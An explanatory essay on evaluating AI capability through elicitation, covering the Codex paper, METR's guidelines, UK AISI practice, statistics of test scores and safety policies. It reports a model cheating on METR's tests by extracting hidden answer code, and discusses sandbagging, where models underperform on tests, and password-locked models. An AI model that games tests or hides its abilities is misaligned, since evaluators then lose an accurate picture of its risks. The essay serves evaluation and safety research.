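# Defining an AI model's capability as the best performance that can be elicited from it

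## Why evaluators separate what a model does from what it can do

In AI testing, a model's capability is the best performance that anyone can draw out of it on a task, which may be much better than what it does when first asked. Evaluators call the process of drawing out this best performance "elicitation". This definition is common among groups that check new models for dangerous abilities, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Several companies that build models have also written it into their safety policies.

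A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights has the model. Pre-training comes first, and adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting how enormous quantities of existing text continue. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on far less data. They may give it demonstrations, which are examples of a task done well, to imitate. Or they may train by reward, in which a program or a person scores the model's own attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

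A prompt is the text a model receives, including the instructions, the question and sometimes a few worked examples. On its own, the model can only answer in text. A scaffold is software that lets it do more by running its commands on a computer, returning the results, keeping notes and repeatedly prompting it for the next step. The computing used in all this is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computing used in training. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

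A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems, each with a handful of automatic tests that a correct program must pass. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are at positions zero and two.

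A model that scores zero on this problem may have refused, replying that a language model cannot write working software and the user should ask a programmer. It may have written a correct function but put a friendly sentence in front of it, so that the testing program tried to run English as Python and crashed. Or it may have counted positions from one, which gives 1 where the answer is 12, and had no way to run its code on the example and notice the mistake. Each failure has a simple remedy: a little fine-tuning against refusals, a line in the prompt about the format, or a scaffold that can run Python. If the model then passes, the earlier zero was mostly due to the setup, meaning the whole way of running the model, and not to the model itself. METR (2024) calls such failures "spurious" in its elicitation guidelines.

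### From the Codex paper to safety policies

The definition that evaluators now use goes back to "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code". The paper presented Codex, a language model with up to 12 billion weights that Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had trained on public Python code. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the HumanEval problems, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, and credit if any one of them passed the tests, the same Codex weights solved 70.2 per cent.

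Simple arithmetic explains that jump. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On the problem of the odd numbers in even positions, Codex had a *p* of 0.17. It would usually fail if asked once, but the chance of a hundred attempts all failing is about 1 in 120 million. On a harder problem, undoing a simple scrambling of text, *p* was 0.005, and at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 39 per cent of the time. Part of this gain comes from using the tests to find a correct program among the hundred. For a further fine-tuned version of Codex, Chen and colleagues report a score of 77.5 per cent when they used the tests to select a program, and 44.5 per cent when they submitted only the attempt with the highest average probability under the model.

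What made the researchers define "capable", though, was a worry about alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its user wants. A model that writes bad code because it can write no better is merely weak. A model that could have written good code and did not has a different problem, and to tell the two apart one needs to know what the model can do. Appendix E.2 of the paper therefore counts a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and gives two conditions, either of which is enough to establish this:

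- People can make the model perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by "model surgery" (direct changes to the model's insides), or by some other technique that draws on abilities already latent in the model and does not add new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task, and it is known that nothing can do that other task without doing this one.

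A model is misaligned if it can tell which of two answers the user wants and can give that answer, but gives the other one.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex was capable of better code than it produced. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. They then put three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy, before each new problem. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it was capable of better code than it produced after buggy ones. They acknowledged that the unusual prompts might instead have made the model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely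 because its training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code. Their argument also required that Codex could detect when the user wanted correct code. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect such an instruction, but did not run the fine-tuning.

The limit on data in the first condition is important. Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens of code, and the researchers saw no improvement in the end result from starting with a model already trained on ordinary text. Its score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 could already program. Training on that scale teaches the model new skills, though the line between eliciting and teaching is hard to draw.

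Beth Barnes, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the definition word for word later in 2021, in a public call for research on measuring alignment. The signs of obvious misalignment she listed included performance of lower quality than the model is capable of, and a large improvement from a prompt change that gave no new information about the task and so would not have helped a human. A commenter objected to the definition's second condition, arguing that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can never know that it must do one task in order to do another, since it may have found some other route. Barnes agreed that the condition needs assumptions about what goes on inside the model. She added that a model might use a piece of knowledge in its plans even though no prompting or fine-tuning could get it to state that knowledge, much as people have skills they cannot describe.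 If she is right, a model may have an ability even when every attempt to elicit it fails.

Barnes later led ARC Evals, a project within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested whether models could keep themselves running on a server, obtain money and make copies of themselves. Her team put a model in a simple scaffold, watched where it got stuck, and adjusted the prompts to see whether a small change would get it through. In December 2023 the project became an independent organisation called METR. By then the purpose of the definition had shifted from2021, when a gap between what a model did and what it could do was evidence of misalignment, to evaluation, where the same gap is a source of error for anyone who has to report whether a model is dangerous.

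The gap between what a model does and what it can do can be large. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Barnes recalled that her team tested GPT-4 before its release without being able to fine-tune it. She said that a prompt in a format other than the one used in training can make a model look "much dumber" than it is. Web pages were another obstacle, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons at the model's request. The team allowed this help because they expected proper tools to arrive soon. GPT-4 still failed at the next obstacle, which gave them some confidence that its weakness was real.

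The idea reached company policy at about the same time. Since September 2023, AI developers have been publishing documents that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such documents and finds capability thresholds in nine and a commitment to elicitation in seven. OpenAI's says that any one-time elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Governments have taken up the idea too. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, in which a model scores lower on a test than it could have. In 2024, METR urged the US AI Safety Institute to say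 more about elicitation in its guidance.

By June 2026, a developer might prepare a model specially to help evaluators elicit its best performance. For an outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software (METR, 2026). METR still did not treat the scores as a robust measurement, because the model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Even with better elicitation, evaluators must decide what counts as completing a task, and here the result depended heavily on that decision. With cheating counted as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. With cheating counted as success, the estimated task length exceeded 270 hours.

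### Why the ceiling

The distinction between what a model does and what it can do matters little to someone choosing a coding assistant, who will get its typical performance. Safety evaluators need to know what the model might do for people who keep trying after it first refuses.

Some of those people may have the model's weights. A developer can publish them, a thief can copy them, and an employee can misuse them. METR notes in an example protocol for testing autonomous systems that this can go badly even if the model has no harmful aims, because whoever stole the weights can do the prompting and fine-tuning. Refusals usually disappear after a small amount of fine-tuning, so a model that scored low only because it refused is no safer once others have its weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that better scaffolds and methods of further training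 could make an openly released model much more dangerous over time. METR (2024) makes the same point about stolen weights in a study of how much later enhancements can add to a model's capabilities.

Tight security over the weights does not remove the problem, because a popular model's many users will together try far more prompts and tools than a small team of evaluators can. Before GPT-4's release, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would get it to do things the team had thought impossible. She told Filan that the outcome fell at the low end of their range. Most of the later improvement came from OpenAI's own continued training. This is reassuring about only one model, and Barnes also said that the field had no systematic way to rule out an untried trick that would work really well.

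The developer may also have a reason to want a low score. If reaching a capability threshold requires costly safeguards, a company could fine-tune its model to fail the tasks in a known test while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who only runs the test would then underestimate the model, while one who tries to improve its score is harder to fool. METR gives this as a reason for elicitation, along with model theft and clever users. Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model performs below its ability on a test, whether because someone trained it to or because the model does so strategically. In 2024, Barnes thought strategic sandbagging was implausible in the models of the time but increasingly plausible in later ones.

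Measuring a model by its best performance can exaggerate the danger it poses. Barnes herself remarked that a model which uses an ability only occasionally, and otherwise fails, is "just not that scary", unless a single success would be enough for a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly accept the exaggeration because underrating a model is much worse, since the developer then releases it without the safeguards it needs. When evaluators overrate a model, the developer loses time or adds unnecessary safeguards, and METR's protocol suggests that the right response to a worrying score is often just to pause and build a better test.

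In practice, "best performance" means the best that a realistic amount of work could elicit, not the best conceivable. METR's guidelines set the target at what "plausible amounts" of further work would reach, and its example protocol is meant for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A team with ten times the money might get a higher score from the same weights. This matters for any capability threshold, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as matching humans across most intellectual work. If capability means the best performance that elicitation can reach, whether a system counts as AGI may depend on how much someone spends on elicitation.

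Barnes expects fine-tuning on good examples to bring out a model's full ability, so long as the model cannot interfere with its own training. For the list of odd numbers, any competent programmer can write a correct function to train the model on, and tests can check the model's answers. But Barnes made an exception for abilities so far beyond human ones that there is no example of success to train on. When a model fails at a task like that, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or nobody has found a way to bring it out.

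## The definition written out, and why a test score is a lower bound

Evaluators usually define capability in words, and the words tend to leave out how much the tester may spend. A formula puts this in. For a model *M*, a set of tasks *T* and a budget *b*, capability is

*C*(*M*, *T*, *b*) = max { *S*(*M*, *T*, *e*) : cost(*e*) ≤ *b* }

*M* is one fixed set of weights, as the developer left them. *T* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it helps to think of it as a large supply of similar tasks from which any actual test draws a sample. The setup *e* includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, any further training and the inference compute. *S* is the model's expected score with that setup. The budget *b* limits the labour, data, training and computing available for finding and running a setup. The formula gives the true maximum for that budget, which is the highest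 expected score among all the setups that fit within *b*, including those that nobody has tried.

The definition has to use an expected score because language models generate tokens partly at random, so the same setup does better on some runs than on others. Almost any text has some tiny chance of being generated, and a model that could produce the right answer once in a billion runs is not capable in any useful sense. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes two versions of a system that can both produce a correct answer with the same resources if someone picks the tokens for them. When they generate the tokens themselves, one succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 40 per cent, and the expected score reflects that difference.

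*C* cannot fall as the budget grows, because every cheaper setup remains available:

if *b* ≤ *b*′, then *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*) ≤ *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*′).

The scores that testers get can break this rule. Extra computing can make a particular setup worse, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that longer runs sometimes hurt performance. *C* does not drop in such a case, because a tester can leave the extra budget unused. A team with a larger budget can also score lower than one with a smaller budget if it searches badly. If *b* consists of several limits, such as one on labour and another on computing, the rule holds only when none of them gets tighter. A team that gives up programmers for more computing may end up with a higher or a lower maximum.

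The budget also has to cover information. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines capability as the targets a system can reach within separate limits on work and on the length of any extra input. In his toy example, a program looks for a secret string of bits by testing candidates in order, and someone may give it the first few bits. If the secret is the last candidate in the list, each bit given halves the number of tests. A 20-bit secret takes 1,048,576 tests with no help, 1,024 with ten bits, and one with all twenty, since the input is then the full answer.

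The same thing happens when a prompt contains the answers to a test, or when fine-tuning has stored them in the weights. Somebody had to work out those answers, so that work should count towards the resources used for the setup. Fixing the setup before drawing the test tasks from *T* also helps, because a stored answer to one task is then of little use on the next.

### Three meanings of "capability"

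Without the budget, the formula gives the best score that any amount of work could get from the model. That score is of little use for describing a model, since enough training could give almost any large model almost any narrow skill. In the Redwood Research essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. GPT-2 would then count as having had this capability all along, as would every larger model since, and the developer wouldn't learn which of them to worry about. In the extreme case, the training replaces every weight, and the score belongs to a new model with the old one's architecture.

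Evaluators therefore normally use "capability" to mean the best performance within a stated budget, which is the formula with a definite *b*. The Codex paper set a loose limit of this kind on fine-tuning data, and METR sets more definite limits on money and time. Measured scores often rise a long way as compute increases, so a figure for "the model's capability" is incomplete without the budget.

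Clymer himself uses "capability" differently, to mean a number that bounds the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many back doors (hidden ways past a program's security) a coding model plants in its developer's software each month. Instead of waiting to see how many it plants, the evaluator builds similar tasks, gets the best performance possible on them, and extrapolates to the real measure.

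This differs from *C* in two ways. First, *C* has a single value for each model, task set and budget, while any high enough number is a valid bound. On a test marked out of 100, for example, 100 is always a valid bound, though it isn't useful. Second, Clymer's number depends on where the model is running. If the developer monitors the model closely and limits what it can access, a valid bound for that deployment may be far below *C*.

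The two ideas are connected because a deployment is itself a setup. If a model's users can spend at most *b*, then any way they use it is one of the setups in the formula, so their expected score on tasks like those in *T* cannot exceed *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*).

### What a test score bounds

In that sense capability is an upper bound, but the phrase causes much confusion because nobody observes *C*, only the scores of the setups they tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that August's versions of the model, shows this confusion. In the introduction, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Later, the report describes the evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", in line with OpenAI's safety policy.

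Both statements can be true if they are about different things. A model at maximum effort will probably score at least as well as the same model at the lower settings that most ChatGPT users get, given the same prompts and tools. But maximum effort is still only one feature of a setup, and the score is a lower bound on *C*. Setting chance aside for now, two inequalities hold:

- expected score of the best setup the testers tried ≤ *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*)
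- expected score of any setup that users within the budget will try ≤ *C*(*M*, *T*, *b*)

Users can score higher than the testers did. The testers could reach 57 and the users 70, while the true maximum could be 75. Sunehag's framework has the same asymmetry. One successful run proves that a task needs no more work than that run used, but proving that the task needs at least that much work requires ruling out every run that uses less, on every permitted input. For a language model, the permitted inputs are all the prompts short enough to fit the budget, and no tester will try them all.

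So an upper bound needs a further argument. Clymer's is that the developer can substitute testers who are at least as able as the people it worries about, and treat the testers' result as a bound on what those people could achieve. Suppose the worry is that lone terrorists will misuse a model through its public interface. The developer could hire a hundred full-time contractors as a red team, a group paid to attack the developer's own system. They probably outnumber the terrorists and are better at the work. The red team is less capable than the whole open-source community, but it can use the methods that community publishes, just as the terrorists can. The developer is then left to compare the red team's labour and skill with the terrorists', which people can at least argue about sensibly.

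The comparison goes out of date as methods improve. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests with the new methods and respond to what it finds. Retesting does not help much once the weights are public, because the developer cannot take the model back, and no red team can match the work of all machine learning researchers.

Clymer also applies substitution to the model. A model may do things in deployment that it does not do for an evaluator, either because it holds back during tests or because real inputs trigger behaviour that test inputs do not. The developer then needs a stand-in at least as dangerous as the deployed model might be, and can try to make one by fine-tuning a copy on the dangerous task. Whether the copy is that dangerous depends partly on whether the training process can distinguish a model's best work from worse work.

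Substitution does not put an upper bound on *C*, because a hundred contractors and all the terrorists may miss the same prompt. *C* is then high, though nobody has yet made use of it. Substitution may still be good enough for the threat in question, but a less able group sometimes finds by chance what an abler one missed, and this is more likely when the group is as large as a popular model's user base. Evaluators can gain some margin by giving testers an advantage that outsiders lack. The "railfree" copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI lent to METR may have been such an advantage.

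*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should report a model's capability as a lower bound, since outsiders may elicit more, and disclose the test conditions so that others know what has not been tried. The paper acknowledges that the same reasoning is the strongest argument for restricting access to models, the policy it mainly criticises. A company that cannot put an upper limit on what outsiders will achieve with a model has a good reason to keep it from them.

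McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, already report results in roughly this way. They gave models far more tokens than usual, replaced earlier parts of long runs with summaries so the models could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately chose simple techniques and offer the results as a lower bound on what simple, general methods can elicit. They recommend stating the test protocol and reporting scores across a range of computing budgets instead of one score at one budget.

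Most published research falls well short of this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited a collection of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Some recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text articles on such models reported which setting the researchers had used. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without the test conditions, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They propose a 13-item checklist for authors. With it, a test score would still be only a lower bound, but readers could see how hard the researchers had tried to elicit the model's best performance.

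### Fifty-seven out of a hundred

Suppose the capability threshold on a test of 100 tasks is 60 tasks solved. With a bare prompt, the model solves 20. The testers rewrite the prompt many times, and with the best version the model solves 31. A scaffold that lets the model run code and check its work raises the score to 48, and adding fine-tuning raises it to 57.

If we ignore chance, these results show that *C* is at least 57 for any budget large enough to cover the scaffold and the fine-tuning. If we are concerned only about users who can do no more than write prompts, the relevant budget is much smaller and the lower bound is 31. The original score of 20 is useful mainly for showing how misleading a quick test would have been.

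The results do not show that the model is below the threshold. The successive improvements were 11, 17 and 9 tasks, and another change to the testing method might add two tasks or twenty. A developer that wants to declare the model safe on this test needs something like Clymer's argument, such as that its testers had better tools and more time than anyone who will use the model. With only three tasks to spare, that argument would have to be very good. A cautious developer might act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

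Chance adds further uncertainty. On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, a setup with a true success rate of 57 per cent has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about five percentage points. A setup with a true rate of 60 per cent would score 57 or lower about three times in ten, so the tested setup may already be at the threshold. The testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its true rate, and therefore *C*, is at least about 49 per cent. They would need about 1,100 tasks to shrink the standard error to 1.5 points, which would make the gap between 57 and 60 equal to two standard errors.

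### When the best score is too high

Those figures are based on the assumption that the testers chose the setup before the test. In practice, testers try many setups and keep the one with the best score, which probably reflects luck as well as the quality of the setup.

If 20 setups each truly solve 50 per cent of tasks and each is tested on 100 tasks, their scores will scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of five points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the standard result that the highest of several independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four draws and 1.77 for 16. For 20 draws the figure is about 1.87, so the best of the 20 setups should score about 59 per cent (50 + 1.87 × 5), although it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one of them reaches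 a threshold of 60 per cent by luck is about 44 per cent.

The best observed score can therefore be higher than *C*. Only a setup's expected score is bounded by *C*, so a lucky run can exceed it. Trying more setups makes under-elicitation less likely but makes this overestimate larger.

The figure of 59 assumes that the setups succeed and fail independently, but real setups rarely do. They share a model and usually the same 100 tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together and doesn't help one beat the rest. Yang and Chen (2026) study a similar problem in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, which looks at public rankings where a company may test many versions of a model in private and submit only the best. They calculate that 27 correlated versions need the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how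 alike the versions are. If the 20 setups behaved like five independent ones, the expected best score would be about 56 per cent.

The effect can be large. Hu and Tang had Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics problems and sorting questions by type. The program kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current instruction on a small selection set, and Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the 600. With 256, the difference was one to five points. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements, so the program had many chances to keep one that scored well only by luck. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that search for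 better prompts. With 16 selection questions, the selection scores overstated GEPA's gains by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

An evaluator can correct the error by rerunning the winning setup on tasks that nobody used to choose it. The lucky setup that scored 59 on the first hundred tasks will average 50 on a new hundred. METR keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends freezing the shortlist of candidates when the search ends and only then scoring them on held-out tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about six points. New tasks correct the error only once, because testers who adjust the setup and try it again on the same tasks are selecting on those tasks too.

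Luck probably added little to the model's score of 57 when the testers picked the best result from a bare prompt, a better prompt, a scaffold and a fine-tuned version, because the gaps between the scores were well above five points. But if the fine-tuned version was itself the best of 20 training runs, its true score could be nearer 50, and the testers would need a fresh set of tasks to find out.

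## How METR, government institutes and developers look for the maximum

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, mainly for tests of how well it can carry out long computer tasks without help. METR wanted evaluators to estimate what the model could do with "plausible amounts" of further work, without doing all of that work. Evaluators do some elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and judge which ones a little more effort would fix. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

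The evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and keeps working towards a goal. They also give it a scaffold, which must at least let it reason in writing before it acts, run commands and read the results, and cope with tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). Evaluators call a model with such a scaffold an agent. If the new agent is noticeably worse at these basics than models of the previous generation, the setup needs more work. When they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever they expect to score highest.

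They then run the agent on practice tasks, find out why it fails, and sort the failures into three classes:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and one small fix cures it on almost every task. For example, a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
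- A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may do harm on other tasks. For example, the model gives up on an approach too soon. If the evaluators tell it to persist, it may waste its time on hopeless approaches elsewhere.

The name "real" is a little misleading, because METR counts a failure as real even if a better scaffold would fix it, as long as that scaffold would take a lot of labour to find or build. A real failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

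Evaluators may stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the other major types of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing as the old ones go away, they may stop after tackling the five most important causes, because the work might otherwise never end.

The agent then attempts a separate set of test tasks, where the evaluators may still repair spurious failures. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures normally count as failures. The evaluators can either repair tradeoff failures during the test, as they would spurious ones, or work on them only during practice and accept any that recur.

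Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains why the agent fell short on each imperfect test run, and an outside reviewer can check their explanations against the transcripts. The evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added for future improvements is large enough. They do not have to show that no such improvement exists. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week. Ideally, another team would later try this, so that everyone could see whether the declaration was right.

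METR also suggests, but does not require, trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, the lock should not affect the final score.

### An agent that checks its work too carefully

Repairing failures during the test changes what the score means. When evaluators count a failed run as a success, the score becomes an estimate of the true maximum instead of a lower bound, because no setup has achieved it. The estimate can easily be too high. In August 2024, while testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR looked at failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. At each jump, the evaluators had the model generate new actions until it produced one without this fault. Four of ten failed runs then succeeded. If METR had counted all ten as successes,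 it would have credited the model with six that failed even after the repair.

The classes can also be hard to apply. Suppose an agent may use two million tokens on a task, spends them all checking its early steps and never submits an answer. METR gives nearly this case as an example of a tradeoff, since less checking would help here but would let mistakes through on other tasks. But METR also counts a failure as spurious if the agent chose a strategy that it could have known was unlikely to fit within the token limit. If the agent's estimates of how many tokens an approach will need are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR classes the resulting failure as real. If the testers set the limit wrongly, the overrun is a bug, which METR always classes as spurious.

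One transcript is rarely enough to tell which of these happened, so the evaluators have to read many runs and see whether the agent nearly always uses too many tokens. If it does, they could try having the scaffold display the number of tokens left. METR recommends this for the opposite mistake, in which an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left, and would combine it with a reminder to check carefully. The reminder would make things worse for an agent that already checks too much. Raising the token limit might also help, but the score would then be for a higher limit.

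How evaluators classify failures can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The model that scored 57 out of 100, against a threshold of 60, might have had five overruns of this kind among its 43 failures. If the evaluators call them real, the score stays at 57. If they call them spurious and count them as successes, the score rises to 62, which crosses the threshold. If they call them tradeoffs, METR's rules allow either score. It is better to fix the scaffold and rerun the five tasks. If the reruns succeeded as often as the repaired GPT-4o runs did, two of the five would pass and the score would be 59.

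METR acknowledges in *Resources*, an overview of its testing materials, that mistakes in classification can push the estimate in either direction. The guidelines contain one safeguard against a developer that wants a low score. If the evaluators' decisions to exclude or rerun tasks significantly lower the total, METR treats that as a sign of gaming.

### How hard a bad actor would try

METR refers to "plausible amounts" of work but doesn't specify who would do it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tries to tie the amount to particular people who might misuse a model. These people differ in how well they know elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford, so each has a different budget in the formula for capability. For example, a trained biologist might recognise a good answer about viruses but be unable to build a scaffold, while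 a skilled programmer might have the opposite problem.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also summarises a checklist the institute wrote for its own teams. The paper calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the checklist covers both. On the science side, researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot study and keep the test data out of the material they use for elicitation. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The craft consists of fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might raise the score. The institute treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

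When the worry is about a novice, UK AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems, because an expert tester would write better prompts and overstate what the novice could get. When the worry is about people with money and skill, it aims to do more specialised elicitation. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, the institute spends another week or two on elicitation by hand and new methods of attack. The most thorough tests take several weeks and may include experiments that measure how much the model helps people with a task.

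This saves labour, but if the quick tests use a poor setup, a dangerous model may look harmless and never receive the better elicitation that would have exposed it. The institute lists this as an open question. It also said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit abilities close to the ceiling that a well-motivated person could reach.

Google DeepMind adopted a similar standard in 2025, under which its testers should put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. The company conceded that there is no clear point at which the effort is enough. The standard still gives people something definite to argue about. A critic can point out, for example, that criminals would fine-tune a stolen model, so a test that used only prompts was too weak. But nobody knows how many motivated bad actors there are or how long they would keep trying, so the testers cannot work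 out when to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes that current tests across the field cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability.

### What companies and governments require

Company policies rarely specify how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies partly on whether the company justifies that its elicitation matches what attackers would do. One company received half marks on this criterion. It promises to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "optimize performance, overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities", but it offers no evidence that this would be as thorough as an attacker's efforts.

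The same policy promises this elicitation only in the in-depth tests, which the company will run if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". This is another problem, because a preliminary test with little elicitation is poor grounds for ruling out that proficiency.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to minimise under-elicitation. It also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion that the testers draw from it) and external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test). The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and developers and evaluators may well disagree about what each of these involves.

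CAISI, the US government's testing institute, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's draft guidance on evaluations, AI 800-2, calls elicitation "performance optimisation". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that guidance and is the most detailed joint advice from governments. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The advice is for independent evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It mostly leaves out tests of agents, which require further choices about scaffolds and tools.

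The network defines elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" a trained model's abilities, up to the level that the purpose of the test requires. That level is not always the maximum. A test of how a model will perform for ordinary customers should use the model as they will. The purpose also determines whether every model should get the same prompt. A single prompt makes comparison simple, but if it suits one model badly, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

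The most concrete instruction is to separate practice from testing. Evaluators should set aside two to five tasks for early exploration, use about 70 to 80 per cent of the rest to try out setups, and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The network calls using the same tasks for both purposes one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Evaluators should also record every setting they try and their reasons for rejecting any of them.

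When a test has few tasks, the split leaves too few for a precise final score. If a test has 100 tasks and the evaluators keep 25 for the final score, a success rate of 57 per cent has a standard error of about ten percentage points, twice the figure for the full hundred. The evaluators could then hardly tell a model at 57 per cent from one well above the threshold of 60. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each set matters more.

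### Days of testing instead of weeks

Outside evaluators have often had much less time than the month that METR had in mind. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's safety report (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and testing ended on 9 September, less than a week later.

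In a basic scaffold, the models struggled to use tools and respond to what happened on the computer, though they seemed good at planning and at writing code in one go. METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by generating several possible actions at each step and choosing among them. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. A scaffold that worked well for older models may therefore suit a new one poorly, and evaluators have to spend part of their limited time finding out whether it does.

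By the end, METR thought that only a small proportion of o1-preview's remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. Many of the others looked fixable, and small changes to the scaffold had already raised performance substantially. METR therefore could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' capabilities, and it expected more compute or a little fine-tuning to improve performance further. Judged by their scores alone, the new models would have looked no better than the old ones.

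Other tests of the o1 models had similar limits. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort". The British and American institutes tested a later version of o1 before its release and described their findings as preliminary and partial (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Evaluators may also have to test a model that is still changing. OpenAI's near-final o1-preview solved 26.7 per cent of a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, given 12 attempts at each, and the final version solved 43 per cent.

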